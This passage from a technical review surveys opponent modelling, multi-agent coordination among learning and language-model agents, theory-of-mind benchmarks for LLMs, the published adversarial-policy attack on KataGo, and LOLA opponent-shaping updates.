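The lemma compares the same policy in reality and in the model, but a planner chooses its policy because it looks good in the model, so the chosen policy is likely to be overrated. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 10, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 12.5 on average, and this overestimate grows as the planner compares more plans. An agent that plans against an imagined opponent will similarly tend to choose plans that only work because the imagined opponent makes mistakes the real one would not. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from using the policy that looks best in the model, instead of the truly best one, is at most twice their bound.

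*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when a planner can avoid this problem. It calls two models exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) is its expected total in the model, this means that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi)$$

for some π and π′. A planner choosing between these two policies would pick the worse one.

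The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists. It considers any set of policies that includes all small variations on some policy. Some pair in the set is in the wrong order unless the ranking is exactly the same in the model as in reality, or all the policies are equally good in one of them. If a small change to a policy raises its value in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are such a pair. This can be ruled out only if the same changes are improvements in both everywhere, and then the two rankings are identical. The result still holds if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies.

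A reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount, however, and the planner may never have to choose between them. The paper therefore also considers reversals in which both differences exceed some amount ε. It uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a "safe horizon", the longest effective planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) at which no such reversal is possible:

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

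Here δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step. If δ is 5 per cent and the agent can tolerate reversals worth up to one step's maximum reward, the safe horizon is about 5.5 steps. Reducing δ to 1 per cent, a fivefold improvement in accuracy, only doubles the horizon to about 11 steps.

These theorems are about a single agent, and they apply to opponents only if the opponent's rule is fixed. An opponent that adapts is harder to plan against, because the plan can change the behaviour it was based on. The paper mentions a similar problem in economics, the Lucas critique, in which a policy based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the policy.

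### Imagining opponents who reason more deeply

Errors also grow with the depth of reasoning. A model of a level-2 opponent contains two more models, one inside the other, and if the innermost is wrong, the outer ones rest on a wrong assumption.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, built an agent that imagines opponents at several depths and learns which of them the real opponent resembles. The agent first trains against many opponents. From the records of these games it learns a model of the environment and a basic opponent model that imitates what the opponents did. When it meets a new opponent, it repeats these steps:

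1. It adjusts the basic model to fit the new opponent's moves.
2. It simulates how it would itself play if the basic model were right, and searches for the opponent's best reply to that play. To rate a reply, it tries random continuations over the next k steps and keeps the one that earns the opponent most.
3. It trains a copy of the basic model to choose these best replies. The copy is the next imagined opponent.
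4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the newest imagined opponent until it has M opponents in all, counting the basic one.

Yu and colleagues call the first three opponents levels 0, 1 and 2. Each round of imagining adds a reply by the agent and one by the opponent, so in our numbering they are levels 0, 2 and 4. Step 2 also optimises against a learned environment model, so it can favour replies that look good only because that model is wrong.

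The agent does not know how deeply the real opponent reasons, so it combines the imagined opponents by Bayesian mixing. When the opponent makes move a in state s, the agent updates the probability of each imagined opponent m:

$$p(m \mid a) = \frac{\tilde{\pi}_m(a \mid s)\,p(m)}{\sum_i \tilde{\pi}_i(a \mid s)\,p(i)}$$

Here $\tilde{\pi}_m(a \mid s)$ is the probability that imagined opponent m would make that move, and p(m) is the agent's earlier probability for m. Suppose the agent gives three imagined opponents probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and they would make the observed move 10, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. The new probabilities are about 17, 62 and 21 per cent. The agent then predicts the next move with a weighted average of the three opponents' move probabilities. It bases the weights on the last ten moves and counts recent ones more, so the weights can change as the opponent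 learns.

Yu and colleagues also derive a bound on the error of this mixture. With three imagined opponents, it is

$$\text{total error} \le \delta_0 + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,\delta_1 + \alpha_2\,\delta_2$$

Here δ₀ is the error in the agent's estimate of its future reward when it uses the basic model. δ₁ is how much that estimate changes between the basic model and the next imagined opponent, and δ₂ is how much it changes between that opponent and the deepest one. α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the two deeper opponents. The basic model's error counts in full whatever the weights are, because the deeper opponents are built from it. If similar states have similar values, the δs are at most proportional to γ/(1 − γ) times the errors in predicting the next state. Errors from depth therefore also grow with the planning horizon.

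Each extra level adds a term to the bound because the bound adds up the changes from one model to the next as if they all led away from the truth. But a deeper model may be closer to the truth than the basic one if the real opponent reasons deeply. If the opponent is shallow, a deeper model can mislead. Partners in language-model teams have the same problem when they misjudge how deeply each other reasons.

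According to a second theorem, the mixing probabilities approach the correct ones as the agent sees more moves. The theorem again assumes the grain-of-truth condition, that the real opponent is one of the imagined ones, and its proof does little more than assert that the probabilities will converge with enough observations. The assumption failed in the experiments for one type of test opponent, which learned only from its rewards and matched none of the imagined opponents. Even when a level matched the opponent, the weights did not always settle on it, because the basic model came from other opponents and the agent had too few observations to correct it.

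The agent still did well. In one test, it played goalkeeper against a shooter in a football simulator. The shooter either kept a fixed policy, learned during play, or both learned and predicted the goalkeeper's moves. The table gives the goalkeeper's percentage win rates.

| Method | Fixed shooters | Learning shooters | Predicting shooters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no opponent model | 40.6 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
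| Meta-MAPG, which trains in advance to adapt to learning opponents | 44.4 | 36.6 | 31.1 |
| Model-based opponent modelling | 59.5 | 51.3 | 64.2 |

When Yu and colleagues removed the deeper imagined opponents, the agent did about as well as before against fixed opponents but worse against the other two types. Some of the benefit came from variety, though. When they trained the extra models on random moves instead of best replies, the agent still did better than with the basic model alone, but worse than the full method against opponents that predicted its moves.

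Adding more levels did not help much. In a simpler game of moving between landmarks, two, three and four imagined opponents gave similar results, and in football two did about as well as three. Yu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. But their most sophisticated test opponents only predicted the agent's next move and responded to it, so modelling a much deeper reasoner would have helped little anyway. The experiments can't separate these explanations. The amount of computation rises in proportion to M and exponentially with k, and Yu and colleagues recommend two or three imagined opponents.

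### Trusting some opponent models for longer than others

With several other agents, a planner may be able to predict some much better than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, limit how long it relies on each model. They bound the difference between the reward an agent expects from its simulations and the reward it really gets. The part of the bound that comes from wrong models is

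$$2r_{\max}\Big[k\,\epsilon_m + (k+1)\sum_j \epsilon_j\Big]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, k is the number of simulated steps, $\epsilon_m$ is the environment model's error, and $\epsilon_j$ is the error of the model of agent j. Each error is the share of the model's probability that is misplaced. The rest of the bound arises because simulations start from recorded situations, which the agents reached using older policies. It shrinks as k grows, so very short simulations aren't ideal either.

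Because the errors of the opponent models add up, one bad model can spoil a simulation even if the others are good. Zhang and colleagues use the most accurate model for all k steps, and each of the others for a number of steps inversely proportional to its error. If k is 10 and three models have errors of 2, 4 and 10 per cent, the agent uses them for 10, 5 and 2 steps. Once a model's steps run out, the agent sends the simulated situation to the real opponent, which returns the action it would take.

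In a cooperative navigation task, this method accumulated smaller errors than using the models throughout. It also needed fewer exchanges between agents to reach a given performance than asking the real agents every time. But it depends on the other agents answering hypothetical questions honestly. Teammates and agents in a training environment might do that, but a rival has an incentive to lie.

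### When a wrong model is worse than none

*Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) tested how accurate an opponent model has to be in Ground War, a simple strategy game in which two armies fight over a network of nodes. It compared two planners. One uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its computation on the first move. The other evolves a complete plan of up to four actions by making random changes and keeping those that help. Without an opponent model, both assume that the enemy gives no new orders.

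The table shows win rates in per cent over 500 games per pairing. H0 and H3 are scripted opponents. H0 attacks when it outnumbers the defenders by three to one, while H3 waits for ten to one and can also move reinforcements.

| Planner | Opponent model | Against H0 | Against H3 | Average against all entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved plan | None | 62.8 | 53.2 | 57.0 |
| Evolved plan | H0 | 65.4 | 48.0 | 51.7 |
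| Evolved plan | H3 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 53.9 |
| Tree search | None | 53.4 | 49.6 | 53.4 |
| Tree search | H0 | 63.4 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Tree search | H3 | 52.2 | 56.6 | 51.3 |
| Tree search | The same tree search | 54.0 | 49.0 | 54.5 |

Both planners did better when they had a correct model of their opponent. An incorrect model lowered the evolved plan's win rate by 5 to 8 points compared with no model, but made little difference to tree search. Across all opponents, both planners did better with no model than with a model of a particular scripted opponent. Tree search did best on average when it assumed that the opponent planned as it did.

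Goodman and Lucas suspected that wrong models harmed the evolved plans more because those plans relied on predictions further into the future. When they cut the plans to a single action, moderately wrong models became harmless, but very wrong ones were still worse than having no model. Errors that build up over time therefore explain only part of the difference. Both planners also had very little computing time, and neither updated its model during a game.

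A wrong model can sometimes help. Goodman and Lucas cite *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant and Bowling, 2006), which studied three-player Spades, a card game in which players bid on how many tricks they will win. Some programs tried to win as many tricks as possible, while more cautious ones tried not to exceed their bids. The trick-maximisers won 25.3 per cent of games when both types modelled each other correctly, but 41.0 per cent when the maximisers wrongly assumed that everyone else was also maximising tricks. Sturtevant and Bowling suggest that the cautious players expected their opponents to understand them, and so mispredicted the maximisers' play.

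This may not be the full explanation. The trick-maximisers' wrong assumption also raised their share of wins, from 46.5 to 56.0 per cent, when the cautious players were already wrong about them. The assumption was partly right, though, because a third of a player's opponents in these experiments were of its own type. But when the cautious players misjudged the trick-maximisers, their own share of wins fell from 74.7 to 53.5 per cent in one match-up and from 59.0 to 44.0 per cent in another.

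Sturtevant and Bowling's remedy is a vaguer model, which assumes only that the other players want to make their bids. When the model doesn't determine which of several outcomes an opponent prefers, the program keeps all of them in its calculations instead of picking one. In the two match-ups above, cautious players with this model won 68.5 and 53.5 per cent. Like restricted Nash response in poker, this approach protects against a wrong model but gains less than a correct specific model would.

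### The attack on Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. It uses tree search, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses the same network for both sides, so KataGo plans against an opponent that plays as it does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2023 by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes an attack on KataGo. The attacker also uses tree search, but it uses KataGo's network for KataGo's turns, so it simulates the opponent it is actually facing. After training against a fixed copy of KataGo, the attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

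The attacker is not especially good at Go. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

Most of this failure seems to come from misjudging the position. Go has two players with opposed interests and no hidden information, so a program that judged every position correctly could play safely without knowing anything about its opponent. Human experts have also learned the attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. They only need to know that KataGo's network misjudges these rings, and do not need to simulate it.

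Opponent modelling still matters in two ways. KataGo's imagined opponent has the same blind spot as KataGo, so the search spends little time on the moves that would capture the ring and is slow to find the mistake. The attacker's model of KataGo also helped it find the weakness, even though that model was imperfect. The main version of the attack uses KataGo's network but not its search, so it underestimates how far ahead KataGo looks.

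In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One trained KataGo on hand-built examples of the attack, another trained it against a series of new attackers, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the earlier attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games against the three defended programs. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. All three defences were meant to improve how the program judges positions, so we can't tell from these results how much a better model of the attacker would help.

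## Language-model teams that misjudge how deeply a partner reasons

Agents that want the same thing can also fail by modelling each other badly. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side, and then back again. They can pass only if exactly one of them moves. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pairs of language-model agents get stuck in this way when each reasons to a fixed depth.

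All the agents used LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Meta released in December 2024. A program around the model set each agent's reasoning level. A level-0 agent received a written description of the situation and chose an action. For a level-1 agent, the program first prompted the model to predict what a level-0 partner would do, then to choose the action that best fit that prediction. A level-2 agent got its prediction from a simulated level-1 partner, which in turn simulated a level-0 agent. Because the program imposed the depth of reasoning, we can't infer from the results how deeply a language model would reason without that constraint.

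The simplest task is a matrix game in which two agents choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds. In each round, both get 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so each agent can score at most 75. An agent sees only its partner's last choice in one version, and how often the partner has chosen each option in the other. Every game starts just after the agents have failed to coordinate.

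In two grid tasks, each agent has to reach its own goal within 30 steps. The agents can't share a square, swap squares or enter each other's goal. The second grid is narrower, so one agent has to back away from its goal to let the other past.

The last task was a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. The agents had 100 steps to put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. Mu and colleagues made the kitchen symmetrical, so the agents could not use the layout to decide who should do what.

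The table shows averages over 30 runs. Higher is better in the matrix game, and lower is better elsewhere. A failed run counts as the maximum number of steps. Ranges cover both ways of assigning the two levels to the two players.

| Levels | Matrix game, last choice (points) | Matrix game, totals (points) | First grid (steps) | Second grid (steps) | Overcooked (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
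| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16.0–22.0 | 28.2–30.0 | 29.9–30.0 | 95.0–99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.1–8.1 | 43.8–44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.1–7.9 | 48.9–51.0 |

Pairs one level apart coordinated well in every task, and the other pairs mostly failed. In the matrix game, the pairs that scored 0 would have averaged 37.5 points if both agents had tossed coins.

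### Working through the matrix game

Suppose both agents chose A in the last round, and each sees only its partner's last choice.

- A level-0 agent expects its partner to choose A again, so it switches to B.
- A level-1 agent expects a level-0 partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.
- A level-2 agent expects a level-1 partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

If one agent switches and the other stays, their choices differ and they score. From then on, agents at every level expect their partner to repeat its last choice and repeat their own, so the pair scores in all 15 rounds. If both switch, they meet again at B and then switch back together. If both stay, they remain at A. These patterns reproduce the scores of 75 and 0 exactly.

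When two agents that see totals keep switching together, they choose A and B about equally often, so the totals stop favouring either option. A little randomness in the model's answers may then lead the agents to choose differently. If two level-1 agents both stay put, their totals never even out.

Mu and colleagues explain the results by the distance between levels, and expect an agent to work best with a partner one level above or below its own. The results could also depend on whether the distance is odd. A level-3 agent would expect a level-2 partner to switch, and would therefore stay. With two options, even-level agents switch and odd-level agents stay, so a pair should succeed whenever its levels differ by an odd number. For example, a level-0 agent and a level-3 agent should also score 75. Mu and colleagues did not test fixed levels above 2, and among levels 0 to 2 the only odd difference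 is one, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Being one level apart is still a good reason to expect success, because the deeper agent models the shallower one correctly, and when rewards are shared, only one agent needs to predict the other and fit in. But a pair can also succeed in other ways. The level-3 agent would predict its partner's actions correctly despite being wrong about how it reasons. The same is true of a level-1 agent paired with a level-2 agent, which it mistakes for level 0.

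A correct model of the partner's depth may also not be enough. Mu and colleagues added a third option, with 5 points for any two different choices, and made the language model's answers more random. With one round of memory, pairs of level-0 and level-1 agents still scored about 74. Pairs at levels 1 and 2 scored 46.5 or 61.0, depending on which agent was player 1, and pairs at levels 0 and 2 scored 64.2 or 66.0. Random choice would give 50. A level-1 agent that expects its partner to move to B can choose either A or C, so a level-2 agent can know how its partner reasons and still not know which option it will pick. Scores varied widely between runs, and the change in randomness may explain some of the difference.

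### Estimating a partner's level

Mu and colleagues' remedy is an agent that estimates its partner's level during play:

1. It imagines a partner at each of levels 0, 1 and 2, and works out what each would do next.
2. It selects one of these predictions.
3. It chooses the action that goes best with that prediction.
4. It observes the partner's real move and records an error for each imagined partner that got it wrong.

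They tried two rules for the second step. Follow-the-Leader uses the imagined partner with the fewest errors. Hedge picks one at random, with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_i e^{-L_i}}$$

where $L_k$ is the number of errors made by the imagined partner at level k. If levels 0 and 2 have each made one error and level 1 has made none, Hedge uses level 1 about 58 per cent of the time and each of the others about 21 per cent.

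Both rules worked well with partners of a fixed level. In the matrix game, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with partners at levels 0 and 2 and 70 with level-1 partners, which fits an agent that starts by assuming level 0 and loses one round correcting this. In Overcooked, the adaptive agents took 44 to 58 steps. In two games that Mu and colleagues describe, the agent learned nothing about its partner for the first four steps because neither was in the other's way. Then both headed for the pot. A level-0 partner tried to enter the square the agent wanted, while a level-1 partner waited. The agent updated its estimate from this move and, on the next step, gave way to the level-0 partner but carried on with its own task beside the level-1 partner.

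When two Follow-the-Leader agents met in the matrix game, they scored 0. If both start by assuming the other is level 0, each expects the other to switch, so both stay. Of the three imagined partners, only the level-1 partner predicted this, so both agents now expect the other to stay, and both switch. The three imagined partners are then tied at one error each, the agents return to assuming level 0, and the cycle repeats. Each imagined partner is right half the time, but the agents always follow the wrong one. Like Nachbar's players, who model each other as biased coins, each agent treats its partner's behaviour as fixed when the partner is also adapting to it.

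Two Hedge agents scored 68.2, because their separate random draws eventually made them act differently. We calculate that they should fail about 1.3 times on average before coordinating, which gives a score of about 69. The randomness lowered their score by about two points with fixed partners at levels 0 and 2. On the two grids, a pair of Hedge agents took 7.6 and 8.6 steps, and a pair of Follow-the-Leader agents took 20.9 and 27.2. In Overcooked, both kinds of pair took about 51 steps.

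Mu and colleagues also tested Overcooked agents with a mix of partners, including a planning program and an agent trained in a population of other agents. The adaptive agents averaged 48 and 49 steps, compared with 56 to 65 for agents with fixed levels. But the population-trained agent, which doesn't estimate anyone's level, also averaged 49. The adaptive agents mostly classed both programs as level 0. Little can be inferred from this about how the programs work, since levels 0 and 2 often choose the same action.

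### Partners trained on copies of themselves

Researchers had seen a related failure with human partners. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, point out that an agent can safely assume its opponent is perfect in a two-player zero-sum game, but cannot safely assume the same of its partner in a cooperative game. In their example, the agent starts its half of a plan worth 8 points but gets only 1 because its partner does something else.

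Carroll and colleagues trained some Overcooked agents with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. They trained others with a simple model that imitated human players, based on about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people then each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in two.

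The agents trained with copies had learned habits that people didn't share. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with a human partner until the partner gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, and stood waiting for the partner to deliver soup from it while the partner was filling the other. They did well with their copies because they had settled during training who would do what, and Mu and colleagues' identical agents failed because they hadn't.

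In simulation, a planner that relied on an inaccurate human model got stuck in loops. Carroll and colleagues considered whether their human model had helped only because it exposed the agents to more varied situations, and suggested training one agent across many kitchens.

Jha and colleagues did this and found that it helped agents play with people, even when the agents had trained only with copies of themselves. But it didn't remove private habits. In a task where two agents have to meet at one of two places, agents trained this way coped well with new places and less well with new partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, therefore trained a set of such agents, then trained another agent to work with all of them. In two kitchens it had never trained in, this agent scored higher with 73 people than agents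 trained by five other methods, and people rated it the most adaptable. Varied training partners can thus replace some of the human data that Carroll and colleagues used.

### Limiting what an agent reads into a move

Agents that train together can also develop habits that work as a private code. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or number so that the team can play its cards in order. Such agents may come to use "green" to mean "play this card", but a partner who didn't train with them would learn only that the card is green.

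Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, prevent such codes by separating how an agent interprets past moves from what it expects next. At level 1, the agent interprets past moves as if a random player had made them. A random player's hint reveals the card's colour but nothing about the player's intentions. For future moves, the agent expects everyone to play as well as it does. It values its position as

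$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\tau^i$ is what agent i has seen and done, and $\tau$ is the full history, including hidden cards. $B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ gives the probability of each full history if everyone had played by the random policy $\pi_0$. $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the expected score if everyone plays by the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 agent, and so on.

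An ordinary level-1 agent expects its partner to act randomly in the future as well, so it rejects any plan that needs the partner's help. Hu and colleagues compare this with off-belief learning in a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light, give up 5 points to let him see the pet, or quit for 1 point. Bob wins 10 points for the team if he names the pet correctly and loses 10 if he is wrong, or he can quit for half a point. Agents trained with copies of themselves use the light, but about half of them use it with the opposite meaning, so pairs from separate training runs score either 10 or −10. An ordinary level-1 Alice quits because she expects Bob to act randomly whatever she shows him. With off-belief learning, she shows him the pet and the team always gets 5 points.

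The maximum score in two-player Hanabi is 25. The table shows how agents score when paired with themselves, with agents from separate training runs of the same method, and with a program that imitates human players. SAD is an earlier method that trains agents with copies of themselves. Its agents used a different network design, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Method | With itself | With separately trained agents | With the human imitator |
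|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary level-k reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Because the level-1 agent ignores its partner's intentions, it scored about three points lower than SAD when paired with itself. Deeper levels recovered those points and still worked with separately trained agents, since every training run adds the same interpretations in the same order. But with agents that signal mainly through card numbers, the average score fell from 16.0 at level 2 to 14.5 at level 4.

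Off-belief learning would not directly solve Mu and colleagues' matrix game, in which players move simultaneously. Hu and colleagues proved that every training run reaches the same policy, but only for games in which players take turns. Players can treat simultaneous moves as turns taken without seeing each other's moves, but the order chosen may change the resulting policy, so they would have to agree on who counts as first.

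### How well current models track nested beliefs

Estimating a partner's level is useful only if an agent can work out what a partner at that level would do. One way to test whether a language model can do this is to ask it where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. This is a fourth-order question because the chain contains four people. But if all four watched someone move the cake, and knew the others were watching, a model can answer from that one event alone.

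*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this shortcut in several popular tests. In Hi-ToM, only 2.5 per cent of the fourth-order questions involved a separate event for each person's belief. The researchers wrote new questions that all did, and tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models answered directly, their accuracy averaged 73.5 per cent on first-order questions, 44.6 per cent on second-order and 20.0 per cent on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol did best, but its accuracy still fell from 92.0 to 32.5 per cent. People who couldn't reread the stories got about 9 per cent of the fourth- and fifth-order questions right.

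Many wrong answers came from stopping too early. In two smaller models that You and colleagues examined, 75 and 50 per cent of wrong fourth-order answers matched the answer to a shorter chain. The over-suspicious receiver in ultimatum games makes the opposite error by attributing a plan to a partner that has none.

With extended thinking switched on, the four main models averaged 60.5 per cent on fourth-order questions. You et al. raised this to 83.2 per cent by having the model record who saw what and who knew about it, then using an ordinary program to follow the chain of beliefs. On a set of 90 questions, the program made no mistakes when given correct records, so the remaining errors came from the model's records.

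More thinking has also lowered accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8 per cent at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3 per cent at its highest. On two easier tests, effort made almost no difference. A moderate amount of reasoning helped a small Qwen3 model, which got 70.6 per cent when Gong and colleagues stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens, or word fragments, compared with 55.8 per cent without reasoning and 48.1 per cent with unlimited reasoning.

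These results are weaker evidence about current models because they come from older systems and a flawed test, Hi-ToM. Later, You and colleagues found that 138 of its 600 questions appear twice with different official answers. Thinking helped a great deal with newer models and better questions.

### Overthinking when partners must coordinate

A model that tracks a partner's beliefs well may still coordinate badly. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language models cooperate readily but are poor at coordinating, and neither larger models nor the usual reasoning methods reliably improve their coordination.

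In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) judged models' coordination more favourably, but their reasoning similarly. They gave more than 20 models questions from an earlier experiment in which people tried to choose the same answer as a stranger without communicating. People often succeed by choosing an answer that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100 when picking a number up to 100. The models did about as well as people on questions from Amsterdam, but clearly worse on questions from Nottingham, where the obvious answer depended more on shared culture.

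More reasoning didn't help GPT-oss-120B and sometimes made it worse. Its longer deliberations often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option, even though Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the list. Any answer in such a game is good if the others choose it too, so an agent can't work out what to choose from the rewards and needs to know what the others will find obvious. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to people raised their agreement to the human level or above. Models from the same family also agreed more often, because their answers were less varied. This similarity helps when agents need to match, but in Mu and colleagues' matrix game it keeps two agents stuck.

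Reasoning seems more useful when a partner's moves carry information. *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on Hanabi in teams of five, and models trained for long reasoning generally scored higher. Scores correlated more strongly with how well players understood the intention behind a hint (r = 0.76) than with how well they predicted a partner's interpretation of their own hint (r = 0.58). This suggests an agent may gain more from understanding its partner's intentions than from adding another layer of reasoning. But another language model graded the interpretations, and the correlations may partly reflect that stronger models do better at everything.

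## Learning agents that try to steer each other's learning

The adaptive agents in the matrix game got stuck because each treated its partner's behaviour as fixed, even though the partner was also adapting. An agent could instead predict how its own behaviour will affect what its partner learns, and choose the behaviour whose effect benefits it most, which researchers call opponent shaping. This can work even when the other agent sees every move, so unlike deception, it doesn't depend on false beliefs.

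The usual test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the cooperator −3. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Repetition makes cooperation possible, because each player can reward or punish what the other did in the last round. Ordinary learning programs usually both end up defecting, because each adjusts to the other's current behaviour.

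### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learning rule known as LOLA. Each agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The parameters θ¹ and θ² set these probabilities for the two agents, and V¹ and V² are the total scores the agents can expect. Agent 1 updates its parameters as follows:

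$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

- $\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1$ is the direction in which agent 1's score rises fastest if agent 2 doesn't change. A naive learner uses only this term, multiplied by its step size δ.
- $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ is how agent 1's score would change if agent 2's policy changed.
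- $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ is how a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's next learning step, and η is the size of that step.

The product of the last two gives agent 1's potential gain through agent 2's learning. Suppose each policy is a single number, and each unit agent 1 adds to its own number directly lowers its score by 1. A naive learner would reduce the number. But suppose agent 1 gains 3 for every unit by which agent 2's number rises, and each unit agent 1 adds to its own number adds half a unit to agent 2's next step. Agent 1 then gains 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 per unit through shaping, which outweighs the direct loss of 1, so a LOLA agent raises its number.

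In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation favours reciprocity. If agent 1 tends to copy agent 2's last move, agent 2 learns that it scores higher by cooperating, and its cooperation raises agent 1's score too. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners mostly learned to defect. The table shows average scores per round from a further test. Second-order LOLA assumes the other agent uses LOLA.

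| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | Naive | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

LOLA scored higher than the naive learner it played against, but the naive learner also scored higher than it would have against another naive learner, so this is hard to call exploitation.

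If we apply the levels to reasoning about learning, a naive learner is at level 0, LOLA at level 1 and second-order LOLA at level 2. Two LOLA agents therefore mistake each other for naive learners, though this does no harm in this game. Second-order LOLA models a LOLA opponent correctly but still does slightly worse against it than another LOLA agent would. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that agents would have no reason to keep adding levels. However, they had tried only rules that improve a policy in small steps, and they expected that a wider search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

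### Knowing how the other agent learns

The basic version of LOLA uses the other agent's exact parameters, which a rival would be unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested agents that estimated these parameters from behaviour in the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. LOLA agents with exact parameters took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, and those with estimates did so about 60 per cent of the time. Naive learners took coins of either colour.

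Even if an agent predicted all of its opponent's moves correctly, it could still be wrong about how the opponent will learn. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, point out that two neural networks can behave identically but have different weights. LOLA's update depends on the weights, so it can respond quite differently to two opponents that play the same way. When the policies were neural networks, LOLA often ended in constant defection even in the prisoner's dilemma.

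Zhao and colleagues' remedy measures a learning step by how much it changes an agent's behaviour rather than its weights. In its ideal form, the rule gives the same update for any two opponents that behave alike, provided the calculation has a single best answer. This form usually requires too much computation, but approximations to it learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA did, including when the agents had to estimate each other's policies.

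### Two riders who each expect the other to yield

LOLA's assumption about its opponent can also do harm when the agent knows every parameter exactly. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, illustrate this with a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. One rider pedals with force x and the other with force y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each tries to minimise a loss:

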